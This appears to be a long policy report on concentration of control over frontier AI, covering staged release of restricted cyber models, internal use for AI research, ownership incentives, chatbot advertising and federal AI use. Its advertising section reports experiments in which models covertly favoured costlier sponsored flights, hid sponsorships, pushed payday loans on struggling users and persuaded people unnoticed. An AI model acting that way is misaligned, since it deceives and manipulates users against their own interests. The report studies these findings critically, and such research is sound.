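The first owner's lead may last longer where AI has to compete against other AI. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human player, but it will still lose to a stronger program on a better machine. Drafting letters and reading scans are probably more like playing against a human, in that cheap AI will be good enough. In cyberattack and defence, financial trading and military planning, the opponent also has AI, so the richest owner may stay ahead for as long as it can outspend the rest.

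### What could stop the catching-up?

All these forecasts assume that followers share in most technical progress. That could change if developers use AI for AI research, because a company with the best private model might find improvements faster than others and keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues mention this possibility only in a footnote, but in 2026 it is no longer hypothetical, since leading developers now measure how much of their research their own models do.

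Suppose a leader is four months ahead and its research speeds up to twice the normal pace while everyone else's stays the same. In a year it makes two years' worth of progress at the old pace, so its lead grows from four months' worth to sixteen. After two years, the lead is twenty-eight months' worth. If followers also speed up, using models only slightly behind the leader's, the lead may hardly grow at all. It is hard to say which is more likely. Research also needs chips for experiments, so producing ideas faster will not help a developer much if it lacks the chips to test them. Fogelson and colleagues point out that their result holds despite some secrecy. As long as shared progress does not stop completely, small developers still approach the leader's performance on measures that have a maximum, though this might take much longer.

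A shortage of chips would also slow followers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing three to four times a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. The estimate is informal and demand is hard to measure, but rents for AI chips rose in early 2026, as expected in a shortage. If computing stopped getting cheaper and only methods improved, by Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2.8 a year, a $1 billion capability would cost about $46 million after three years, compared with $17 million if chips also improved at their usual rate. Companies that own data centres or signed long contracts before the shortage can carry on, while latecomers have to pay more or wait.

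### Would a crash help the largest firms?

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator under President Obama, warns that a financial crash could strengthen the leaders' advantage. He thinks a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

US spending on AI data centres is reasonably comparable in scale to its past spending on railways. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* reports an estimate by the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh that the data centres will take 3.63% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. Railways took 2.24% a year between 1870 and 1890. After the panic of 1893, companies that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt. The track survived, but fewer people controlled it after bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many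 of the companies into a few large systems.

In AI, a crash would probably hit developers and data centre companies with large debts first. Google and Microsoft have income from other businesses and could acquire chips, staff and models cheaply, but a crash would hurt them too. In Senate testimony in June, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. These companies also own shares in the developers they might want to rescue. Sharma (2026) reports in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. A crash would turn gains like that into losses.

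Anthropic would be hard to absorb because it has a large cash reserve and its founders can block a merger. Smaller developers have neither protection, so Wheeler's warning applies more to them. A crash could also help newcomers by flooding the market with used chips, as cheap fibre-optic cable left over from the 2001 telecoms crash helped later internet companies. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China could benefit in the long run. If so, the lead would pass from American companies to Chinese ones but would not be more widely shared.

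### Who had the first computers?

Computers also started with governments and large firms. The US Army paid for ENIAC, which was finished in 1945, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. In 1951 the US Census Bureau took delivery of the first UNIVAC, which cost more than $1 million. That year J. Lyons and Company, a British chain of tea shops, began running business calculations on a machine it had built itself. General Electric was using a UNIVAC for its payroll by 1954. Ordinary people could not buy a ready-made home computer in a shop until about 1977.

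The lead over the public therefore lasted about thirty years, but the lead over other powerful organisations was short. The Soviet Union had a working electronic computer by 1951. Remington Rand, which sold the UNIVAC, soon lost its commercial lead to IBM, which then dominated the industry for decades. IBM had been slower to sell electronic computers, but it already supplied punched-card machines to many large offices, and its sales force knew those offices. IBM's lasting advantage came from its existing customers, which supports Pilz and colleagues' point that a leader can keep its market after others have caught up with its technology.

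AI has spread much faster than computers did, since anyone with an internet connection can use a model on the day of its release. But even rapid spread does not undo what the first owners have already done. ENIAC's first major job was a calculation for the design of the hydrogen bomb, and the United States tested one in 1952, twenty-five years before the home computer.

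## Who gets to use the strongest systems first?

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each gave a selected group access to its strongest model before selling it more widely. These cases only partly fit the premise that whoever supplies the capital decides the first uses. The developers' managers chose the first users, and there is no sign that outside investors had a formal role. The US government, which had paid for very little of this work, forced one developer to suspend all access.

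### From staff to public

A new model normally reaches the developer's own staff first, then government testers and selected partners, then paying customers. Free users come last, and some models never reach them. Developers call this staged release. A government may both test a model and be one of its first users.

Developers can also give different groups different versions of a model. In November 2026 Anthropic offered its best model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 had safeguards that blocked or weakened its answers on dangerous subjects, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was the same model for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable scored 74.6%, so ordinary customers lose almost nothing on that kind of work. Restricting access to Mythos matters mainly in cybersecurity and parts of biology.

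| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| First outside users | 11 named organisations and more than 40 others, announced 7 April | Organisations in the Daybreak programme, from 3 September | Members of the Fairwind programme, from 30 September |
| Wait before a general version went on sale | Nine weeks, for a later model of the same class | Days, according to OpenAI's plan | 13 days |
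| What stayed restricted | Advanced cyber and biology work | Advanced cyber work | A version with looser cyber safeguards |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company decided against general release and offered the model for defensive work to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use, roughly its average daily revenue in the first half of the year.

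At least four of the eleven named partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They may have received early access because of their investments, or because an attack on their software would hurt more people than an attack on almost anyone else's. If Anthropic had only wanted a private advantage, it might have excluded Google, a direct competitor, though it also depends on Google for chips.

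On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the criterion is that a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had them, which is at most about one in a thousand of those likely to need them.

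In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 publicly. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cyber and biology requests and passes them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Rerouting these requests may simply have been a cruder solution that was ready sooner, but the change also shows how much discretion Anthropic had over its own rule.

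Later in June the US government issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes the suspension as brief and says the government has since set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful models before release. Once the government approved, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". The episode is strong evidence against the premise about capital, because the government stopped people from using a model it had not paid for, made by a company that was still fighting the Defense Department in court.

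Access has widened since then. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security teams, and it now has a separate programme for life scientists. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. The main obstacle for most organisations is therefore passing the vetting. Some may also object that Anthropic, by default, keeps their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

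### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted Astra's cybersecurity abilities for longer than the rest of the model. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got Astra first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days". The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Even the short wait for access annoyed users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for it.

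OpenAI gave full cyber access to a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders once it was confident in how the model behaved, but set no date. By November it also had GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists among the rivals of Mythos 5.2. Because the first testers are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI chose them for the importance of their software. They can check this, at least partly, for Mythos Preview.

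### Gemini 4 Argon

Google had a programme for early users, Fairwind, in place before Argon was ready. Flynn (2026) announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with priority for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others rely on. It already had more than 650 partners. These defenders began to receive Argon on 30 September. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that Google planned to give them and its own internal teams a version without cyber guardrails. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access.

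Thirteen days later, Google opened Argon to outside developers and paying subscribers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode*. The cheapest subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, and free users still had no access. Thirteen days would be very little time to repair the world's software. Google's own security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The defenders' main head start comes from the permissive version, which Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list as available only to approved Fairwind members even after the general release.

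### Who was left out

The developers do not appear to have published figures on rejected applicants, so most of the evidence on exclusion comes from their admission rules, which favour large organisations. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that Google runs background checks on applicants, that only a member's internal security staff may use the cyber model, and that members may not share or resell access. A small clinic without a security team could not meet these conditions. Applicants must also go through a Google Cloud account team, so an organisation that uses another cloud company must first become a Google customer.

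The clinic still benefits when Microsoft or Apple uses a restricted model to repair the operating system on its computers. But if the clinic depends on an obscure booking program, perhaps nobody with access to the model will ever check that program's code.

Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after free code that thousands of companies build into their products. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing, and it let maintainers apply for access. It later began a grant programme, which started with a few larger pilot grants, according to SecurityWeek. Access alone may not help a volunteer much, though, because someone has to check every flaw the model finds and then write a fix.

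Ordinary models could also frustrate vetted professionals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. A defender testing a repair may ask for the same attack code that a criminal would. OpenAI responded in August with a more permissive model for approved users.

Foreign governments also depend on decisions made in Washington. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises an article by Emanuele Rossi, who asks how far American allies can count on keeping their access. The June suspension gives them reason to doubt that they can, although some foreign organisations have joined Glasswing and Fairwind.

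### Protection or private advantage?

The safety case for limited release rests on how long repairs take. After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it and write a fix, and every user has to install that fix. An attacker needs only one machine without it. If both sides got a strong flaw-finding model on the same day, attackers could exploit new flaws while defenders were still fixing them. Flynn calls the time defenders gain by getting the model first an "adaptation window".

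There is some evidence that this works. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers fixed it before Anthropic made it public. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so the number found overstates how much safer anyone is. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, which runs on a generally available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Defenders can therefore fix many flaws without a restricted model.

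The head start is also short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating three months later. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on general tests, and they will be harder to restrict once they reach this level.

Critics object that the same rule gives insiders a private advantage. Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers" in cybersecurity, because firms now compete on access to models as well as on staff, data and infrastructure. Early use of Mythos Preview may have helped the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks against smaller rivals. The developers gain too. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

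A developer would restrict a dangerous model whether its main motive was safety or commercial interest, so the restriction is poor evidence for one over the other. Knowing whom developers refused would be more useful. If the main motive is safety, we would expect developers to give non-customers the same chance of access as customers whose software is equally important, to leave harmless uses open, and to relax the limits as safeguards improve. If it is commercial, we would expect access to depend on how much an organization invests in the developer or spends on its products.

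On the evidence so far, the safety explanation fits Astra and Argon fairly well, because customers either got access for ordinary uses quickly or were due to get it. Mythos Preview is harder to judge, because Anthropic withheld it even for harmless uses but lacked adequate safeguards at the time. Google's requirement that applicants be cloud customers looks commercial, although existing customers may also be easier to vet. An auditor with access to the accepted and rejected applications could compare organisations of similar importance. The auditor could also check whether early users repaired software that other people depend on or mainly improved their own products.

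### What developers do with models before release

None of these limits applied to the developers' own use. TechCentral.ie's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model* reports that Google's staff were already using Argon for coding, research and writing when the company announced it. Argon agents also changed how Google's data centres use memory, which freed more than 300 tebibytes, about as much as 20,000 ordinary laptops have. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google said two weeks later that Argon had increased the code changes its AI agents submitted by more than 35%, and that nearly a third fewer changes had to be reversed. These are the company's own figures, and more code does not necessarily mean better products. Still, competitors waiting for the release could not get the same help.

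Internal deployment matters most when a developer uses an unreleased model to build the next one, because that could turn a short lead into a much larger one. Cotra (2026) warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leader could then keep its best model to itself. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in April 2026 between selling Mythos Preview to everyone and not using it.

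The best-known measure of internal use comes from a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, in which Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which would raise the figure if those models overrate Claude's role.

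Nor is 26% of the work the same as 26% of the progress. Suppose the percentage refers to working time, Claude finishes its share instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. The research would then take 74% of the original time:

*1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast*

The true effect could be larger, because Claude may also help with work that people lead, or smaller, if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips. The percentage also doesn't measure how much of the work relied on models that outsiders could not buy. If released versions of Claude did most of the work, rivals could have had the same help.

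Outsiders have little power over internal use. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's emergency office, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model when they offer it to others, but not when their own staff start using it. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model passes a set amount of training compute, though most other duties begin only when the model goes on the market. The White House accord promises auditors who could look at internal systems, but it isn't binding. The federal vetting process is also voluntary, and it applies before release, so a company that planned to keep a model to itself would have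 no reason to enter it.

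## Does company ownership change what AI is used for?

Companies need to make money from AI, and according to the premise about owners' aims, this leads them to use it in ways the public would not choose. The ideal test would take two similar company-owned developers, transfer one to a different kind of owner, and compare what each did with its models. Nobody can run that test, because there are only a few frontier developers and a change of owner usually comes with many other changes. The best available evidence comes from economic theory, from an industry where ownership changed hundreds of times, and from studies of AI that each test part of the premise.

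### Why a private owner both cuts and improves

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. If a contract could describe every aspect of the service, the choice would not matter, because either provider would have to deliver what it specified. But real contracts leave some decisions open, and the owner makes those decisions.

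Suppose a government wants an AI helpline for people claiming housing support. The contract requires an answer within a minute, but no court could measure whether the answers are good. The helpline's manager could switch to a cheaper model, which would save $100,000 a year but make the advice worse, an $80,000 loss to the public. She could also have each answer checked against the caller's records, which would be worth $120,000 a year after running costs. Working out the switch would take $40,000 worth of her time, and designing the checks would take $50,000 worth.

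If she owns the helpline, she can switch models without asking anyone and keep all the savings. To profit from better advice, she has to negotiate a higher price, and the theory assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. If she is a public employee, she needs approval for either change. The government could also use some of her ideas without her. In this example, it could get half of their value that way, so she bargains over only the other half and ends up with a quarter of the total.

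| Thousands of dollars a year | Cheaper model | Checking answers |
|---|---|---|
| Net value to everyone | 100 − 80 − 40 = −20 | 120 − 50 = +70 |
| Her gain as owner | 100 − 40 = +60 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
| Her gain as employee | 5 − 40 = −35 | 30 − 50 = −20 |

She makes neither change as an employee but both as an owner, which leaves everyone together $50,000 better off despite the worse model. But if the checks were worth only $60,000, even as an owner she would skip them and still switch to the cheaper model, so private ownership would leave everyone together $20,000 worse off.

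Hart and colleagues proved a general version of this. Under their assumptions, a private owner always has lower costs, but quality can be higher or lower. Public ownership is most clearly better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and new ideas would bring little benefit. The same reasoning applies to a regulated company, since regulations have gaps too. Their analysis initially assumes that officials want what is best for the public. But a corrupt official might privatise a service to collect a bribe, and one who wants public employees' votes might refuse to privatise anything.

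Competition discourages an owner from lowering quality if customers can judge it, because she then has to lower her price too. Hart and colleagues thought customers could judge the quality of most goods, perhaps including education, but probably not health care. People use AI assistants both for tasks where they can judge the answer and for tasks where they can't. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but someone who asks about a symptom or a loan may never learn that there was a better answer. If the theory is right, company ownership should do the most harm in tasks where users can't judge the answer.

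### Deaths in nursing homes

Private equity firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them at a profit within three to seven years, which gives them an unusually strong reason to raise profits quickly. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened when such firms bought American nursing homes. Their data, revised in 2023, cover 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals and 4.2 million short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans.

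They first compared deaths before and after each purchase with deaths at other for-profit homes over the same period. Deaths rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. This was probably an underestimate, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase.

To account for differences in how ill patients were, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a nursing home nearby. Whether the closest home belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill a patient is. They compared patients who lived relatively close to a home owned by a private equity firm with those who lived farther away, and estimated that going to one raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about 2 percentage points, an increase of 11%. That implies roughly 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

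The details fit the theory. Government programmes provide about 75% of an average nursing home's revenue, at daily rates that do not depend on quality, and earlier research found that patients hardly respond to published ratings. After a home was bought, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. But the homes also hired more registered nurses for their sickest patients, and some patients may have benefited slightly.

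This comes close to a causal estimate. The effect remained when Gupta and colleagues looked only at very large chains that had stayed about the same size, so it does not seem to come from small homes joining big companies. But the method assumes that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. Patients who lived near and far were similar in age, sex and recorded illness, which supports that assumption without proving it. The buyers also chose which homes to buy, so the effect might differ in other homes. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality.

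The comparison's biggest limit as a guide to AI is that every home in it was already run for profit. The deaths are therefore evidence about the strength of an owner's profit motive in a market where customers judge quality badly, but they don't show whether a government would have run the homes better. The same caution applies to AI companies, whose owners face different amounts of pressure to make money.

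### What do companies use their chips for?

According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes chips that outsiders rent and chips that run Google's Gemini models for business customers. Google's research division, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with internal uses such as recommendation systems, which choose the videos and advertisements people see.

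Meta has no cloud business. Third-party estimates suggest that it split its compute about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. If half of them still ran recommendations, that was about as much compute as Anthropic used in total. The share running recommendations was probably lower by then, because Meta had started to favour frontier AI, and Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative.

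Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising, which helps explain why it uses so many chips to hold people's attention and choose which advertisements they see. Epoch AI notes that both Google and Meta credit AI for recent growth in their advertising businesses. But these examples do not prove that company ownership causes this use, since Oracle is also a company and mainly rents its AI chips to others. How a company uses its chips evidently depends a great deal on what it sells, so company ownership alone is not enough to predict their use.

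The cloud half of Google's figure is even harder to interpret. Google Cloud's customers include rival developers such as Anthropic, and a hospital or university can rent the same chips as an advertiser. Google earns money from renting out this compute, but the figure doesn't indicate what customers use it for.

There is also little to compare these companies with. About 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States, but companies seem to own most of those projects too. The US national laboratories own large computers and use them for scientific simulations as well as AI research. But Congress funds them to do science, so they differ from Meta in purpose and funding as well as ownership.

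### What do company researchers study?

Companies also decide what many AI researchers work on. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They worried that work with public value but little commercial value would suffer. Their figures don't measure what researchers study, though, and company researchers might still choose the same questions as professors.

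*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Strauss and colleagues, examines 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, drawn from 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Over time, the companies' papers dealt more with work done before a model's release, such as testing it and training it to behave as intended, and less with problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on persuasion, addictive features, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

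A company has a reason not to publish evidence that its product manipulates people, since a court or regulator could use it. This may explain part of the pattern. But companies also have unreleased models to test, which universities lack. Companies may also study persuasion or addiction and keep the results private, in which case their publications would give a misleading picture of their research. University researchers often cannot see how people use a commercial model, so they may avoid a subject because they lack data.

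Comparing institutions that differ in so many ways cannot isolate the effect of ownership. A more informative study would follow researchers who moved from a university to a company and compare their topics with those of colleagues who stayed. Even then, some would have moved because their interests had already changed.

### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising creates a more direct conflict, because the user is not the one who pays. In May 2025, Google began showing ads on desktop in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised ad revenue within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026).

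That is less than 1% of what OpenAI earned in 2025, but it could grow a lot. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers. Roughly 17 out of 18 users therefore had no subscription, but OpenAI still paid to answer their questions.

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a "last resort". A non-profit formally controlled OpenAI both then and when it began showing advertisements, so the company's need for revenue seems to explain the shift better than any change in who controlled it.

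So far, the companies' official rules keep advertisements separate from answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) lists their policies as of May 2026. ChatGPT could show advertisements below responses to people on the free plan or the cheap Go subscription. Perplexity, an AI search company, let users buy products through its assistant but said that advertisers could not pay to appear among related products. Advertisements below an answer may annoy users, but they do not make the answer worse. Critics worry more that companies will eventually let sponsors influence the answer.

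### Will an assistant favour a sponsor?

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Instructions from the assistant's operator, which a user would not normally see, encouraged but did not strictly require the model to favour airlines that paid a commission. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

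Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

A model that did well on one test could do badly on another. When Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored flight to a user who had already chosen a different one, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

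Because Wu and colleagues picked the sponsoring airlines at random, a model's preference for a particular brand cannot explain the results. The experiment is good evidence that a short instruction can make many models act against the user's interest, but it does not show that any developer gives such an instruction. It also does not test the effect of company ownership, because a ministry could just as easily tell an assistant to steer people away from an expensive benefit. The differences between developers' models could come from the developers' values or from incidental details of training.

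Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, even though their developers had nothing to gain from the sale. The most likely explanation is that developers train models to follow an operator's instructions, and the models do so even when the user loses out. However, the exact rates are sensitive to how the experiment is run. In an early attempt, a limit on the length of the grading model's output made one rate appear to be 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%.

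They also found that users could easily defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut the open-weight models' rate to 1.0% and the OpenAI models' rate from 53.0% to zero. This only helps people who think to ask, and it is little use when the product itself is harmful. In another test, operators told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive short-term loans. The open-weight models promoted them to a user in financial trouble in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

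### Will people follow the advice?

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

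The last column of the table shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed nothing count as zero.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
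| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first in a chat made no clear difference to how often people chose them, compared with the search page. That rate more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade people, though the chatbot rarely lied. Persuasion worked best when the chatbot raised doubts about the other books or described them only briefly, tactics that are hard for customers to recognise as advertising.

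This result is the closest to a causal estimate in the evidence on AI. The researchers randomly assigned people to the persuasive chatbot, so the instruction to persuade must explain nearly all of the difference. The finding about labels is slightly weaker, because they tested the labelled chatbot on different participants, about two weeks after they finished testing the unlabelled one. The 5.7-point difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. Labels may help a little, but most people were clearly willing to follow a chatbot that they knew was promoting something.

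The experiment measures influence but not harm. The chatbot's searches returned the five books that best matched a request, and one of these was sponsored at random, so the sponsored book was probably about as suitable as the others. When offered a dollar instead of the book they had chosen, participants were about as likely to keep the book whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. Wu and colleagues' sponsored flights were clearly worse for the customer, but no real customers took part. Running the flight test with real buyers would show how much money people lose. Choosing a $7 book in a single session may also be a poor guide to how people choose a mortgage with an assistant they have used for years.

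The advertisements below ChatGPT's answers are most like the neutral placement in this experiment, which had little effect. An advertiser would presumably pay much more for the persuasive version. That gives a company a strong financial reason to put sponsored content in the answers themselves, even if it has no current plan to. The change might be hard to spot, because answers can stay good in other respects. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports that prompting chatbots to include advertisements lowered their scores by only about 2% on some standard tests.

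Companies also have reasons to limit how much their chatbots promote sponsors. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer of the people who had used a persuasive chatbot wanted to keep their book. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how chatbot companies combine advertising and subscriptions, cites an experiment in which disclosing an advertisement made people trust the assistant less. A company that sells subscriptions or business software could lose more from this distrust than it gains from sponsors. It would also risk breaking American law on deceptive advertising. Senator Edward Markey has introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

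### When companies serve the public

Advertising also pays for free AI, which many people want. About 850 million people used ChatGPT each week without a consumer subscription, and no government or charity offers an assistant on that scale. *Monetizing Intelligence* points out that the abilities that make an assistant useful can also make its advertising more valuable, so a company that sells advertisements has some reason to improve its free version. It also has a reason to hold something back, because people will only pay for a subscription if the paid version is better.

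Companies also sometimes give away science. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and in 2021 opened a free database of its predictions with a European public research institute. A year later, the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Academic groups had worked on the problem for decades, but probably none of them could have matched DeepMind's budget.

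DeepMind was less generous with the next version, AlphaFold 3, which it published in May 2024 without the code and with a ban on commercial use of its online service. By then a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the technology to develop drugs. After scientists complained, DeepMind released the code for academic use that November. Both versions had the same owner, but a commercial rival could have gained much more from AlphaFold 3. This fits the idea that companies share most freely when they have little to lose, although two cases are weak evidence.

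Competition can make companies behave better, regardless of their preferences. In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertisements and used the promise to market it against ChatGPT. Anyone who dislikes advertisements can switch in a few minutes, which is much easier than moving a frail parent to another nursing home. Even among nursing homes, competition seems to help. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that found private equity ownership made nurses more available in competitive markets and less available where a few homes dominated.

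But customers can't punish a company for bias they don't notice. In the book experiment, only 22% of people who used an openly persuasive chatbot, and 15% of those who used a subtle one, said they had seen any bias. A developer whose assistant quietly talks down the alternatives may therefore keep users it would probably lose quickly if it filled the screen with advertisements.

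## What do governments use AI for when they control it?

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. About 21% were for science, 8% for law enforcement and less than 2% for processing benefits. The government appears to use AI mostly for research and office work, but these figures leave out the armed forces and the intelligence agencies.

The premise that owners' aims differ from the public's is less obvious for governments than for companies. A government doesn't need to profit from AI, and in a democracy voters can remove it. But it has police and soldiers, and the people who run it usually want to stay in power.

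### What American agencies disclose

US law requires most federal agencies to publish a list of what they use AI for. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* rebuilds the 2025 list from the official file.

| Topic | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and IT | 818 | 23% |
| Science | 758 | 21% |
| Law enforcement | 285 | 8% |
| Health | 272 | 8% |
| Delivering other services | 150 | 4% |
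| Processing benefits | 56 | 2% |
| Energy, transport, finance, cybersecurity and "other" | 526 | 15% |
| No topic given, or one not shown separately | 746 | 21% |

Tax has no topic of its own. The Treasury, which includes the tax service, listed 129 uses, or 3.6% of the total.

Each entry counts once, whether it is a tool that three scientists are testing or a system that handles millions of claims. Only 1,040 of the uses were in operation. Changes in reporting also affect the totals. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found that NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 in a year, mainly because it began to include research projects. The increase was enough to make science the most common topic.

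The "high-impact" label is a better guide to how much AI affects people. Agencies must apply it when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious consequences for something like a person's rights or safety. They applied it to 445 uses, and 130 of these (29%) were in law enforcement, which accounts for only a small share of the agencies' AI uses overall. Nearly half of all law enforcement uses had the label, compared with about 9% of the others.

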